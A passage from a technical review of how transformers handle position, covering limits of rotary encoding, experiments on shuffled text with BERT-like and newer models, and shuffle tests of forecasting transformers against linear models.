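Wu and colleagues turn the trade-off into a bound. For a context of M tokens, they class a pair as fast if it turns by at least Γ/M radians per token, where Γ is a constant. All the slow pairs together can then change the score by at most Γ√h/M when a key moves by one token, again relative to the overall size of the score. If the head needs a change of at least ζ at some distance, the fast pairs must supply the rest. Their share r of the score's size therefore has to satisfy

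r ≥ (ζ − Γ√h / M) / R

where R depends only on the rotation speeds. The right-hand side grows with M, so a longer context requires a larger fast share. But over many turns, a sum of fast rotations behaves much like random noise with an average near zero. The more this noise outweighs the slow part, the more often it reverses the preference. The minimum rate of reversals therefore rises with M too, and beyond some length it exceeds whatever rate the task can tolerate. From there on, the head must fail in at least one of the two ways.

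The theorem applies to a single head in a single layer, with one fixed query and one fixed pair of keys. It requires that every entry of the head be rotary, that the score difference stay close to a normal distribution at each length considered, and that the minimum rate of reversals cross the tolerated rate within those lengths. A context shorter than the limit may still be unsafe.

The constants are also very conservative. In one check at 32,768 tokens, only 8 of the 64 pairs in Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, counted as fast under the strict threshold. When Wu and colleagues measure scores in practice, they use a threshold about a thousand times lower, which they chose to fit the data. The theorem is therefore more useful as evidence that a limit exists than for predicting the length at which a particular model will fail.

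Trained models also use the pairs unevenly, whereas the normal approximation of Du and colleagues assumes that no single speed dominates the score. In the first layer of Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues found that one pair accounted for 92% of the total squared strength in 40,960 score differences. That pair turned by only 0.54 radians (31 degrees) over 32,768 tokens, so a preference that rests mainly on it is far from random at that length. *Frequency Bands in RoPE* (Oka, Saito and colleagues, 2026) reports a dominant pair of this kind in several models. Removing the rotation from all slower pairs had little effect on performance, which suggests that the models barely use them.

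Barbero and colleagues proposed another way around the limit: leaving part of each query and key unrotated. The unrotated part adds the same amount to a key's score at every distance, so it can keep a preference for that key steady. Because this amount does not change with distance, the model still needs the rotated part to distinguish two positions of the same key.

### Diagnosing and adjusting trained models

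Wu and colleagues looked for both weaknesses in Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran each model on 2,211 examples in 49 task settings from nine benchmarks, where a setting is a task at a particular length or difficulty. The tasks included retrieving items by key, answering questions about documents, sorting text and keeping track of people and objects. They recorded queries and keys from the 5% of heads in which the fast share varied most between tasks. They then calculated the scores the same content would have produced at other distances. From these, they estimated each setting's rate of reversals and calculated its average response to one-token moves, and they ranked the settings on both.

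Reasoning tasks tended to rank worse on reversals, and retrieval with several keys tended to rank worse on insensitivity. The relative rankings in the two models were fairly similar, with a correlation of 0.66. The type of task explains only part of the pattern, because length also matters. In Qwen3-8B, the tasks of locating a person and locating an object both ranked worse on insensitivity at about 8,000 tokens, but worse on reversals at about 16,000. This fits the theory, since more pairs have time to rotate in a longer text. The rankings are relative, so a setting can rank badly on reversals even if reversals cause few of its errors.

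Wu and colleagues then adjusted the models without retraining them. In settings that leaned towards reversals, they weakened the fast part of the score in the selected heads or stopped its rotation, and in the others they strengthened that part. They tried several strengths and, where none helped, repeated the search on a larger set of heads. The best adjustment improved accuracy in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen3-8B and in 32 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The largest gains were 20 and 25 percentage points.

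These gains are weak evidence, because Wu and colleagues chose the best adjustment on the same examples they used to measure it. The 20-point gain in counting objects was a rise from 1 to 6 correct answers out of 25. The 25-point gain in returning the list item next to a given one was a rise from 0 to 3 out of 12. In 15 of Qwen's 31 improved settings, the gain was a single question. The published results also cover only the direction of adjustment that the diagnosis recommended for each setting, so they don't show whether the opposite direction would have done worse.

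The most convincing gain came on 150 questions about which topic came first, second or third in a conversation, where order clearly matters. Strengthening the fast part raised Qwen's accuracy from 58% to 66% and Llama's from 74% to 80%. But the useful range was narrow. Doubling the fast part reduced Llama's accuracy on these questions to 35%, and multiplying it by 2.5 reduced accuracy to zero.

The diagnosis clearly failed in one case, the list task in Qwen. It rated the task as highly prone to reversals, which implied that the fast part should be weakened. On the shortest lists, every version of this adjustment lowered accuracy, from 50% to between 25% and 42%. The size of the drop is uncertain because there were only 12 examples, but one would expect a drop if the fast pairs carry the information about neighbouring positions.

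### What rotation adds in principle

In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) ask which patterns a masked transformer can recognise in strings of any length. They assume ordinary softmax attention and fixed numerical precision. They describe these patterns in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what has happened so far. Its formulas are built from simple statements, such as "the symbol here is a", using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to earlier positions.

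Jiaoda Li and Ryan Cotterell showed in 2025 that without positional encodings, the only such operator available is "something occurred earlier". It can express more patterns when nested. For example, "the string starts with a" means that an a occurred earlier and nothing occurred before it. But no combination of these statements can single out the position immediately before the current one, so a model of this kind cannot recognise "the string ends with a" or "an a is immediately followed by a b" at every length. The patterns it can recognise form a smaller class than the star-free languages that Lin and Barcelo reported for best-match attention.

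Rotary encoding adds a different ability if the rotations are periodic, meaning that every pair returns exactly to its starting angle after a fixed number of tokens. Jerad and colleagues prove that the model can then also use the remainder when a position number is divided by a fixed number, and gains nothing else. For instance, if a pair makes half a turn per token, it points the same way as at the start token in even positions and the opposite way in odd ones. An attention head can detect the difference by comparing the current position with the start token. This lets the model recognise strings of even length, or strings that repeat "ab" from beginning to end. It still cannot recognise adjacent symbols in general, or tell whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because the rotation depends on a token's position, not on which symbol it is.

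Ordinary rotary encoding lets a head favor the key k steps back, within limits. Its fastest-rotating pair of dimensions turns by 1 radian per token, so a head can give a key at distance d the score C cos(d − k), which is highest when d equals k. The score never repeats exactly as distance grows, because the encoding is not periodic: no whole number of radians makes up a whole number of turns. However, 44 radians are almost exactly 7 turns, and 710 radians are even closer to 113 turns, so keys at distances k + 44 and k + 710 score almost as high as the key at distance k.

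For a wrong token to get less than 1/22,000 of the right one's weight, there must be a gap of 10 points between their scores. The scale C then has to be about 250 to exclude a token 6 places from the target, about 64,000 for one 44 places away, and about 5.5 billion for one 710 places away. Rounding erases the gap well before C gets that large. Real heads combine many speeds, which helps break such near-ties. For any given length, some combination of speed, scale and precision is enough, but Jerad and colleagues do not obtain one model that works at every length.

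They also trained small models to classify strings of up to 40 symbols and tested them on strings of 41 to 500. They measured the longest length up to which a model made no mistakes. For ordinary rotary encoding, they tried seven bases and averaged the results over 15 training runs for each.

| Pattern | No encoding | Ordinary rotary encoding, range over seven bases |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with a | 470.5 | 146.9 to 402.9 |
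| Contains a immediately followed by b | 92.9 | 46.1 to 61.9 |

Rotary encoding did worse than no encoding on both patterns at every base. At six of the seven bases, all but the original 10,000, it did better on strings that end with "a", where the model needs to look only one step back. On the two patterns that require remainders, the best models with periodic rotations made no mistakes up to length 500, while ordinary rotations did not generalise perfectly at any base.

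The second row of the table is surprising, because recognising adjacent symbols requires the operator that ordinary rotation provides. Part of the explanation may be that the proofs leave some pairs unrotated, whereas the trained models rotated all of them. Jerad and colleagues suggest that rotation helps a model find a nearby symbol but disturbs its access to distant ones. They expect partly rotated models and hybrid models to suffer less. Models trained with periodic sine and cosine vectors also fell short of the theory, learning neither remainder pattern even though these vectors have the same power in principle as periodic rotations.

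### Can many heads and layers make up for the limits?

Wu and colleagues' theorem restricts only a single comparison in a single head, and Qwen3-8B has 1,152 heads. One head can match content with its slow pairs while another uses its fast pairs to find the preceding token, as some heads in Gemma 7B do. Wu and colleagues recommend designs that give heads complementary roles. This division has a drawback, however. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama (2025) found in a controlled experiment that rotary encoding leaves some dimensions of a head little used.

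Du and colleagues reject this reply, and report from their own experiments that many heads and layers are not enough to overcome the limitations. Retrieval performance suggests that this is too pessimistic, at least for matching content. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) notes that current models can find a single fact among hundreds of thousands of tokens with almost perfect accuracy. This would be very unlikely if every head's preferences were close to random at such distances. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) examined four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that recall over long contexts requires heads that copy information from earlier text. Rotation speed affects how these heads work, but evidently does not prevent them from forming.

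It is also debatable whether losing the preference for nearby tokens is a failure. In *HoPE*, Chen, Lv and colleagues (2025) argue that a steady decline of attention with distance is an outdated goal, because users now expect models to retrieve information from anywhere in a text. In the models they analysed, attention declined with distance only locally and followed a U shape over the whole text.

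Another problem with rotary encodings is that they break down on texts longer than any in training. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) traces the breakdown to sink tokens, which absorb a head's attention when the head has nothing useful to retrieve. Sink tokens work because queries and keys form tight, separate clusters. The additional rotation in longer texts spreads these clusters until they overlap, so the sinks absorb less attention.

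The evidence that models have trouble with positions is stronger, but long contexts can't be the whole cause. Zhang and colleagues found that models that retrieve facts almost perfectly often fail to return one of the last few items in a short list. In their two-line example, Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model since superseded, usually misidentified the second-to-last line of a code snippet. In a text that short, the slow pairs have barely rotated, and the fast pairs easily separate neighbouring tokens.

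## Word order in language: tests on shuffled text

Transformers' trouble with positions matters less if language rarely depends on word order. Between 2020 and 2022, several research groups scrambled the words they gave to language models and found that scores on standard tests often fell by only a few points. This could mean that transformers barely use word order, or that most of the test questions can be answered without it.

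Most of these experiments used BERT or a close relative such as RoBERTa. These are masked language models, which are trained to predict hidden words from the words on both sides. They have no causal mask, so without their trainable position vectors they would be permutation equivariant.

### Pretraining on scrambled sentences

Sinha, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis*, trained several versions of the same RoBERTa model on 16 gigabytes of books and Wikipedia articles. For one version, they shuffled the words within every sentence so that no word kept its place. For another, they shuffled the text but kept runs of four words together. They trained a further version on the natural text but gave it no position vectors.

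They then fine-tuned each model, training it further on examples of a particular task, this time with the words in normal order. Most of the tasks came from GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests. They added PAWS, where the task is to judge whether two sentences that share most of their words mean the same thing. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Pretraining | Sentiment (SST-2) | Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | Same meaning, shared words (PAWS) |
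|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural order | 93.8 | 92.5 | 86.1 | 94.5 |
| Shuffled, runs of four words intact | 92.5 | 91.7 | 83.8 | 94.3 |
| Shuffled words | 90.4 | 89.1 | 82.6 | 89.7 |
| Natural order, no position vectors | 83.2 | 77.6 | 63.4 | 57.2 |
| No pretraining | 82.0 | 62.2 | 65.7 | 56.6 |

Pretraining on shuffled words lowered average accuracy across GLUE and PAWS by only 3.3 points. Sinha and colleagues conclude that pretraining succeeds mainly because the model learns which words occur together, and much less because it learns grammar.

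The result is weak evidence about permutation invariance, however, because the shuffled models still had position vectors. Only the model without them was insensitive to order, and on PAWS it did hardly better than a model with no pretraining. Its weakness comes partly from the training method, because every gap in a passage contains the same marker. Without position vectors, the model must make the same prediction for every gap and can learn little. This may be why its score fell even on sentiment, which rarely depends on word order.

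The models pretrained on shuffled text could also learn normal word order during fine-tuning. When Sinha and colleagues shuffled the fine-tuning examples as well, accuracy on normal test sentences fell noticeably on all but two of the tasks. The small losses in the table therefore show that a model can do without natural word order in pretraining if the fine-tuning data has it.

The gap is much larger on grammar tests done without fine-tuning. In one test, the model has to choose between a singular and a plural verb when another noun stands between the verb and its subject, as in "the keys to the cabinet are". The normal model was right 91% of the time and the shuffled model 59%, compared with 50% for guessing. On a second set of sentence pairs, the normal model scored 88% and the shuffled model 71%. A third set, which used random replacement words, showed no clear difference, but its results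 varied widely between training runs.

### Order that survived the shuffling

Ravishankar, Abdou and colleagues (2022), in *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)*, replied that the shuffled text still contained some order. Sinha and colleagues had shuffled whole words before splitting them into tokens, so the pieces of a word such as "un-break-able" stayed together in the right order. The model could therefore still improve its predictions by attending to neighbouring positions. Ravishankar and colleagues trained their own small models and found that the position vectors kept less structure when they shuffled the pieces instead of whole words.

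Short sentences also keep some of their order by chance. In a fully random ordering of n words, a given pair of neighbours stays together in the same order with probability 1/n, which is one in five for a five-word sentence and one in 25 for a 25-word sentence. Even when the pieces are shuffled, a model can learn something about position because short and long sentences tend to contain different words.

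To check what the original shuffled model had retained, Ravishankar and colleagues trained a simple classifier on its internal vectors for pairs of words from normal sentences. The classifier identified which word came first 72% of the time, compared with 80% for vectors from the normal model and 50%, no better than guessing, for vectors from the model that had no position vectors. Information about position therefore passes through the network, but this doesn't show that the shuffled model learned any grammar, since a classifier can succeed using the positions alone.

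Ravishankar and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harder tests, with these scores in per cent.

| Test | Natural order | Shuffled words | No position vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes and effects (COPA) | 61.6 | 59.7 | 55.6 |
| Yes/no questions (BoolQ) | 77.6 | 72.4 | 66.0 |
| Pronouns (WinoGrande) | 62.9 | 55.7 | 52.7 |
| Reading comprehension (ReCoRD) | 73.5 | 61.1 | 23.8 |

Pronoun tests use sentences like "Sid explained his theory to Mark but he couldn't convince him". "He" is Sid, because Sid did the explaining. Swapping the two names changes the answer to Mark, although the words are the same. WinoGrande and ReCoRD were filtered to remove examples that a model could solve from word associations, and they show the largest losses in the table. Guessing gives 50% on WinoGrande, so shuffled pretraining removed more than half of the normal model's advantage over chance.

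### What a small drop means

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) changed word order only in the test sentences, not in training. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on six GLUE tasks with two possible answers. They kept only examples that the models had classified correctly, with equal numbers of each answer, so accuracy started at 100% and guessing would have given 50%. They then shuffled the words of one sentence in each example.

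On five of the tasks, between 76% and 89% of the predictions stayed correct. On the sixth, CoLA, which asks whether a sentence is acceptable English, accuracy fell to 51% because the models rejected nearly every scrambled sentence. An order-blind model would have kept all of its predictions on all six tasks, since it would have received the same words, so the CoLA result rules out order-blindness in these models. The models were also less robust than the 76% figure suggests, because at that level they had lost about half of their accuracy above chance.

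A RoBERTa sentiment classifier rated "the film's performances are thrilling" positive with full confidence, and did the same for three scrambled versions. The word "thrilling" is enough to give the answer, so the model can ignore the order and still get the right answer. Researchers call a text stripped of its order a bag of words. The bag of words for "dog bites man" is enough to tell whether the sentence mentions an animal, but not who got bitten, because "man bites dog" has the same bag and the opposite answer.

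Suppose that 90 out of 100 test items are like the film review, and that in the other 10 the words alone leave two equally likely answers. An order-blind model would get the 90 right and, on average, guess half of the rest correctly, for a score of 95%. A model that used order perfectly would score 100%, only 5 points more, even though the order-blind model guesses on every item where order matters. A small drop in score after shuffling may therefore only show that few test items depend on order. Shuffle tests in time series forecasting have the same problem.

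*Word Order and World Knowledge* (2024) lists three possible explanations for small drops in performance when text is shuffled: the tasks don't require word order, the models don't rely on it, or the shuffling leaves the essential order intact. It adds that these explanations had not yet been widely validated. In its test of word analogies, pretraining on shuffled text raised or lowered performance only slightly, while removing the position vectors lowered it substantially.

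Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues (2021) separate the first two explanations in *Studying word order through iterative shuffling*. They fine-tuned BERT on normal text and tested it on scrambled sentences. They also used GPT-2, an early left-to-right language model from OpenAI, to search for the most probable order of the scrambled words without access to the original order, and gave BERT the result.

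On MNLI, accuracy was 83.7% with the original sentences, 65.5% with random order and 79.4% with the inferred order. On sentiment, the figures were 91.9%, 80.7% and 86.0%. Word order thus added little information for these tasks beyond the words themselves, but BERT still depended heavily on having the words in a sensible order.

The same was true of predicting the next word. Whitammer and colleagues hid the order of the seven tokens just before the one GPT-2 had to predict. With the true order, GPT-2's top guess was right 38.1% of the time. When they averaged its predictions equally over all 5,040 possible orders, accuracy fell to 14.3%. When they weighted each order by the probability GPT-2 gave it, accuracy recovered to 36.3%. GPT-2 rated the true order most probable in 83% of cases.

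The most probable order of the words can still be wrong. One of their sentences described an essay by Mao Zedong that furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. The search returned a fluent sentence in which Marx and Lenin wrote the essay and the thesis was Mao's. Sinha and colleagues make a related point about models that might unscramble their training text. They say that syntax concerns the actual order of a sentence, while a bag of words can at best reveal the likely order.

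### Sentences where only the order differs

A better test of whether a model ignores word order compares two meaningful sentences that contain the same words. Papadimitriou, Futrell and Mahowald (2022) ran this test on BERT and GPT-2 in *When classifying grammatical role, BERT doesn't care about word order... except when it matters*. For each layer of each model, they trained a small classifier to predict from a noun's internal vector whether the noun was the subject or the object of its verb. They trained the classifiers on 864 subjects and 864 objects from ordinary sentences.

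In most ordinary sentences, the words themselves suggest which noun is the subject and which is the object. A chef is more likely to chop an onion than the other way round, so a classifier can do well on average without using word order. Papadimitriou and colleagues therefore took sentences from a collection with grammatical labels and swapped the subject and object, producing pairs such as "The chef chopped the onion" and "The onion chopped the chef".

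In the higher layers, the classifiers identified the roles in both versions with high accuracy. Since the two sentences contain the same words, the difference must come from word order. The early layers mostly reflected the role a noun usually has, and information about its actual role built up gradually through the network. An average over ordinary sentences would have hidden this, because nouns in those sentences nearly always have their usual role.

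The classifiers might have learned only that subjects tend to come early in a sentence. To test this, Papadimitriou and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on sentences in which no word had moved by more than two places. This preserved each word's rough position, but accuracy on nouns in unusual roles dropped almost to chance, so the exact word order was necessary. The experiment shows that the models' vectors distinguish the roles, but not how much the models use this distinction when they perform a task.

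Pham and colleagues found cases where word order had little effect on models' answers. They used two tests in which a model judges whether two sentences have the same meaning, and swapped two nouns in one sentence of each pair. This often changes the meaning. For example, swapping "marijuana" and "cancer" in "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" makes it a question about smoking cancer. Yet 87% of the models' answers stayed the same on one test and 97% on the other.

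These models had learned from pairs in which shared words usually indicate the right answer. PAWS uses the same task, but its pairs share most of their words whether or not they mean the same thing. RoBERTa reached 94.5% after training on it, which suggests that the failure came from the training examples. Yu and Ettinger (2021) raised the possibility that the distance between swapped words reveals some of the answers in PAWS, which would inflate this score. But a model needs information about order to measure that distance, and RoBERTa scored only 57.2% without position vectors.

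### Other languages and other word orders

English marks subjects and objects mainly by their position, while Russian and German also mark them with word endings. Models might therefore tolerate scrambling better in languages with such endings. Feldman, Barak and Peng (2026) tested this in *A Typologically Grounded Evaluation Framework for Word Order and Morphology Sensitivity*, using English, Chinese, German, Spanish and Russian and two multilingual masked models from around 2019, mBERT and XLM-R. They hid one content word in each of about 300 sentences per language, scrambled the sentence, and measured how often the model predicted the exact word.

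Full scrambling reduced accuracy by 91% to 98% in both models and all five languages. For XLM-R, it fell from 30.3% to 0.6% in English and from 29.3% to 1.3% in Russian, so the Russian endings did almost nothing to preserve accuracy. Even when Feldman and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere in the model's top five, no score on fully scrambled text exceeded 6.7%. A milder version moved only content words and left words such as "the" and "of" in place. In English, it moved only 16% of the words but cut XLM-R's accuracy to 16.6%.

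These losses are far larger than those on GLUE, probably because only one word counts as correct for each gap, and much of the evidence for it lies in the neighbouring words. When a model classifies the sentiment of a review, by contrast, several words may point to the same answer.

Large drops can also mislead, because a model may fail on a scrambled sentence that is unlike anything in its training data, even if the necessary information is there. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that their scrambling removes both word order and grammatical form, and they had no human scores for comparison. Still, a model that ignored word order would have filled the gaps equally well in the original and scrambled versions.

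Training a new model on each word order avoids the problem of testing a model on text unlike its training data. *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models* (Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues, 2026) did this for ten European languages, using 650,000 sentences per language from speeches in the European Parliament. The models were small left-to-right transformers similar in design to Llama.

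For each sentence length, they drew one reordering at random and applied it to every sentence of that length. Anyone who knows the length and the rule can undo the change, so the text keeps practically all of its information. The probability of drawing a given reordering was proportional to

e^(−θd)

where d is the smallest number of swaps between neighbouring words that restores the original. A large positive θ leaves sentences almost unchanged, θ = 0 makes all orders equally likely, and a large negative θ reverses the sentence.

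Mayer Martins and colleagues then measured surprisal, the average of −log p over the text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. In every language, surprisal was highest around θ = 0. Reversing an order typically changed surprisal by only about 6% of the increase that irregular order caused. Reversing a sentence keeps neighbouring words together, while an irregular order separates them, so these models seem to depend more on regular local patterns than on the direction of those patterns.

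Languages with relatively free word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no more robust to shuffling than English or French. Vocabulary statistics, such as the share of a text made up by the 100 most frequent words, predicted the differences between languages much better. Shuffling pieces of words raised surprisal more than shuffling whole words, particularly in the Baltic, Slavic and Finno-Ugric languages, which tend to have more pieces per word. This supports Ravishankar and colleagues' point about shuffling whole words.

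The higher surprisal may partly reflect left-to-right prediction, since the reordering depends on sentence length and the model must start predicting before that length is available. Mayer Martins and colleagues also trained only transformers, so their results don't show whether a recurrent model would handle irregular order better.

### Rebuilding scrambled expressions

A model that can recover the meaning of scrambled text may still be sensitive to word order. People can often work out what a scrambled sentence means, but they don't confuse "dog bites man" with "man bites dog". The newest of these studies measures how well models can restore the original order.

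*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (Kang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced OrderProbe, a test built from 3,543 fixed four-character expressions in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. For example, the Chinese characters for "topple", "state", "topple" and "city", in that order, describe a woman of extreme beauty. Each expression has one standard order, unlike a scrambled sentence, which may have several acceptable solutions. The model receives a scrambled expression and has to return the original and explain its meaning.

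Kang and colleagues tested twelve models between October 2025 and January 2026, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. These are far more capable than BERT, though newer models have overtaken them. Human participants attempted a sample of the same items. The table shows how often each group restored the exact expression, in per cent.

| Script | Humans | Average of twelve models |
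|---|---|---|
| Simplified Chinese | 88.6 | 25.2 |
| Traditional Chinese | 84.1 | 20.3 |
| Japanese | 72.8 | 19.7 |
| Korean | 46.5 | 5.7 |

The scores depend strongly on the prompt. Across all scripts, the models averaged 21% with a plain request, 31% when asked to reason first, and 37% when given three worked examples. DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 20% to 62% with reasoning. When the models had to return only the expression, without explaining it, they restored 43.5% of a 200-item sample. A good part of the gap between the models and humans may therefore come from the form of the task.

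The models also did better on familiar expressions, restoring 31% of common ones and 10% of rare ones in a smaller sample. They often explained an expression's meaning correctly even when they failed to restore it, which is robustness in the sense above.

Failure on OrderProbe is not evidence that a model ignores order. The right answer depends only on which four characters are present, so a model that ignored their order would still have the information required to find it. Such a model would also give the same answer to all 23 scrambled versions of an expression, apart from differences in how the tokeniser groups neighbouring characters. The tested models instead did better when more of the original neighbours stayed together. Among expressions that they could explain well in normal order, they restored 18% when no two original neighbours were still together, 29% when one such pair remained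 and 40% when two did.

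## Time series forecasting: the challenge from linear models

Scrambled numbers reveal much less than scrambled text, which still reveals its topic because each word has a meaning of its own. Temperatures of 20, 21, 22 and 23 degrees suggest that the next reading will be 24, while the same readings in reverse suggest 19. A forecaster that receives the readings without their order can use only statistics such as their average and spread.

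In *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022) base their case against transformers on the difference between text and time series. They argue that self-attention is good at finding elements related in meaning, such as words in a text. A single electricity reading has hardly any meaning to match with another, so the order of the readings matters most, and attention alone ignores it. They accept that positional encodings preserve some of the order, but argue that attention still "inevitably results in temporal information loss".

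Yun's approximation theorem shows that transformers don't have to lose information about order, but trained transformers might still lose it in practice. Zeng and colleagues ran several experiments to show that they do.

### One layer against five transformers

Earlier papers had compared forecasting transformers with models that predict one step, feed the prediction back in and predict the next, so that errors build up. Zeng and colleagues suspected that the transformers had won largely because they predict all future steps at once. They therefore built the simplest model that does the same. If x is the list of the last L values and T is the horizon, meaning the number of future values to predict, the forecast is

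Wx

where W is a matrix of learned weights with T rows and L columns. Each predicted value is a weighted sum of the past values. With 336 past steps and a horizon of 96, the model has 32,256 weights, while the transformers in the comparison have millions.

Order is built into this model because each weight applies to a fixed position in the input, so the latest value always gets the weight for the last position. If the data has several variables, such as readings from many traffic sensors, the model forecasts each one separately using the same weights.

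The linear model has two variants. DLinear splits the input into a moving average and a remainder, and applies a separate linear layer to each. NLinear subtracts the last value of the input from every value in it and adds it back to the forecast, which helps when the level of a series shifts between the training and test data.

The linear models were tested against five transformers designed for forecasting: FEDformer, Autoformer, Informer, Pyraformer and LogTrans. Four of the nine datasets, including the hourly ETTh1, contain the load and oil temperature of electrical transformers in power grids. The others cover road traffic near San Francisco, the electricity use of 321 customers, eight exchange rates, weather in Germany, and influenza-like illness in the United States. The table shows the mean squared error at a horizon of 96 steps on five of the datasets, along with the error from repeating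 the last value.

| Data | Best linear model | Best transformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rates | 0.081 | 0.148 | 0.081 |
| Traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Electricity | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| ETTh1 | 0.374 | 0.376 | 1.295 |

Zeng and colleagues report that the linear models reduced the error by 20% to 50% in most cases. The reduction was at least 20% in 21 of the 36 combinations of dataset and horizon, and under 1% in the closest. The only transformer result that beats the linear models is Pyraformer's mean squared error of 1.420 on the illness data. This must be a misprint, because the mean absolute error next to it is 2.012, and a mean squared error can't be smaller than the square of the mean absolute error.

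However, the comparison was uneven because the linear models received 336 past steps and the transformers only 96. Zeng and colleagues explain that linear models underfit on short inputs, while these transformers tend to overfit on long ones. The choice affected some results. When the plain linear model also received 96 steps, its error on ETTh1 at the shortest horizon was 0.400, compared with 0.376 for FEDformer, which also had lower error at the three longer horizons.

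But the unequal inputs don't explain most of the gap. In *A Time Series is Worth 64 Words*, Nie, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) ran FEDformer, Autoformer and Informer with six different input lengths on eight of the datasets and kept the best result for each. DLinear still had a lower error than all three in 29 of 32 comparisons.

### The shuffle test

Zeng and colleagues tested whether the transformers use order by shuffling the input values before the models added positional information, so each value got the encoding for its new position. In a milder version, they swapped the first and second halves of the input. The table gives the published rise in error, averaged over four forecast horizons.

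| Model | Exchange rates, shuffled | Exchange rates, halves swapped | ETTh1, shuffled | ETTh1, halves swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 27.26% | 46.81% | 81.06% | 4.78% |
| FEDformer | −0.09% | 0.20% | 73.28% | 3.44% |
| Autoformer | 0.09% | 1.12% | 56.91% | 0.46% |
| Informer | −0.12% | −0.18% | 1.98% | 0.18% |

Informer's averages for the two datasets appear to be swapped. Its results at the individual horizons imply a rise of about 2% on exchange rates and a fall of about 0.1% on ETTh1. Shuffling barely affects Informer on either dataset.

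Zeng and colleagues conclude that the transformers preserve little of the temporal order, since the linear model's performance dropped more in every column. The ETTh1 results contradict any general version of this claim, because transformers' performance there dropped by 73% and 57% when the order changed, which could not happen if they ignored order.

Swapping the halves of the input reduced accuracy only slightly on ETTh1, even for the linear model. Each half of the 96-hour input is exactly two days, so every value keeps its hour of the day. The models seem to depend mainly on the daily cycle in this dataset. Exchange rates have no such cycle, and the most recent value is the best guide to the next ones, so a linear model becomes less accurate when an older value takes its place.

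FEDformer and Autoformer are also poor tests of self-attention. Autoformer replaces it with a measure of how well the series matches delayed copies of itself, and FEDformer works with the frequencies in the series. Zeng and colleagues credit these features for the models' sensitivity to order on ETTh1. That is plausible, but it would mean that the models' insensitivity to order on exchange rates isn't evidence about standard self-attention either.

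Informer is closer to the original design, but it also changes the attention. Aguilera-Martos, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *Local Attention Mechanism*, explain that Informer computes proper attention weights for only about 5 ln(n) of its n queries, with the logarithm rounded up. The other queries return the average of the values. With 96 inputs, 25 queries get proper outputs and the other 71 get the same average. Each token's own content still passes around the attention layer, but they consider the loss of information a major drawback and found that the original transformer significantly outperforms Informer. The shuffle test didn't include any model with standard self-attention.

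Informer does use order on some data. On Traffic, removing its positional embeddings raised its error from 0.719 to 1.035 at horizon 96, and from 0.864 to 1.472 at horizon 720. FEDformer and Autoformer did slightly better without theirs at horizon 96, perhaps because they also receive the date and time of each step. *Large language models surpass domain-specific architectures* (2025) reports that shuffling reduced the performance of Informer and two other time series models by 15% to 18% in the analysis of fetal monitoring recordings.

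### Shuffling in training or only in testing

A shuffle test that shuffles only the test inputs measures how much a trained model depends on the order it learned, while one that also shuffles the training inputs measures how much the original order helps when the model could adapt to the shuffling. Zeng and colleagues don't say which they did, and the public code page for their models, *LTSF-Linear*, lists scripts for the other main experiments but none for this one.

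The inputs were probably shuffled only at test time, because the linear model's error on exchange rates at horizon 96 rose from 0.080 to 0.169 when the two halves of each input were swapped. If the model had been trained on swapped inputs, it would have learned the same weights in swapped positions, and its error would not have risen.

A rough calculation gives almost the same increase for a model trained on the normal order. Suppose an exchange rate changes each day by an independent random amount with mean zero and variance s², so that the best forecast is the latest value. The expected squared error is then s² after one day, 2s² after two days and so on, and averages 48.5s² over 96 days. After the swap, the last place in the input holds a value 48 days old, which adds 48s² to the average error and roughly doubles it. The actual error rose by a factor of 2.1.

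According to one description of the experiment, the swaps were random. But a linear model trained on random swaps could average the two values that might be the latest, and under the same assumption its error would rise by only about a quarter. The full shuffle presumably followed the same procedure as the swap.

*Decoding Naturalistic Speech from fMRI with Temporal Modeling and Multimodal Alignment* (2026) applied one fixed shuffle to the frames of every brain scan sample, in both training and evaluation. This keeps all the information, because each position still has a consistent meaning. But the accuracy of one model, NOEMA, fell by 4.26 points, so its design benefits from having neighbouring frames next to each other. The exchange rate test can't measure this kind of benefit, because its models weren't trained on shuffled data.

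### Whether lost order explains the errors

On exchange rates, the critics are right that the transformers failed to use the order of the values. Repeating the last value gave an error of 0.081 at horizon 96, while the best transformer had an error of 0.148. Even this simple forecast depends on identifying which value came last.

But losing the order can't be the whole explanation, because a linear model with shuffled inputs did better than these transformers did with inputs in their proper order. In the same experiment, the shuffled linear model's error at horizon 96 was 0.133, compared with 0.161 for FEDformer and 0.152 for Autoformer. It had lower errors than both at the longer horizons too. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the transformers did worse because they overfit to sudden changes in noisy financial data and then predict the wrong trend.

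Their step-by-step simplification of Informer supports the same conclusion. They first replaced its attention layers with linear layers, then removed its other components except the embeddings, and finally kept only one linear layer. Every version received 96 past steps as input. The errors at a horizon of 96 steps were as follows.

| Version | Exchange rates | ETTh1 |
|---|---|---|
| Informer | 0.847 | 0.865 |
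| Linear layers in place of attention | 1.003 | 0.613 |
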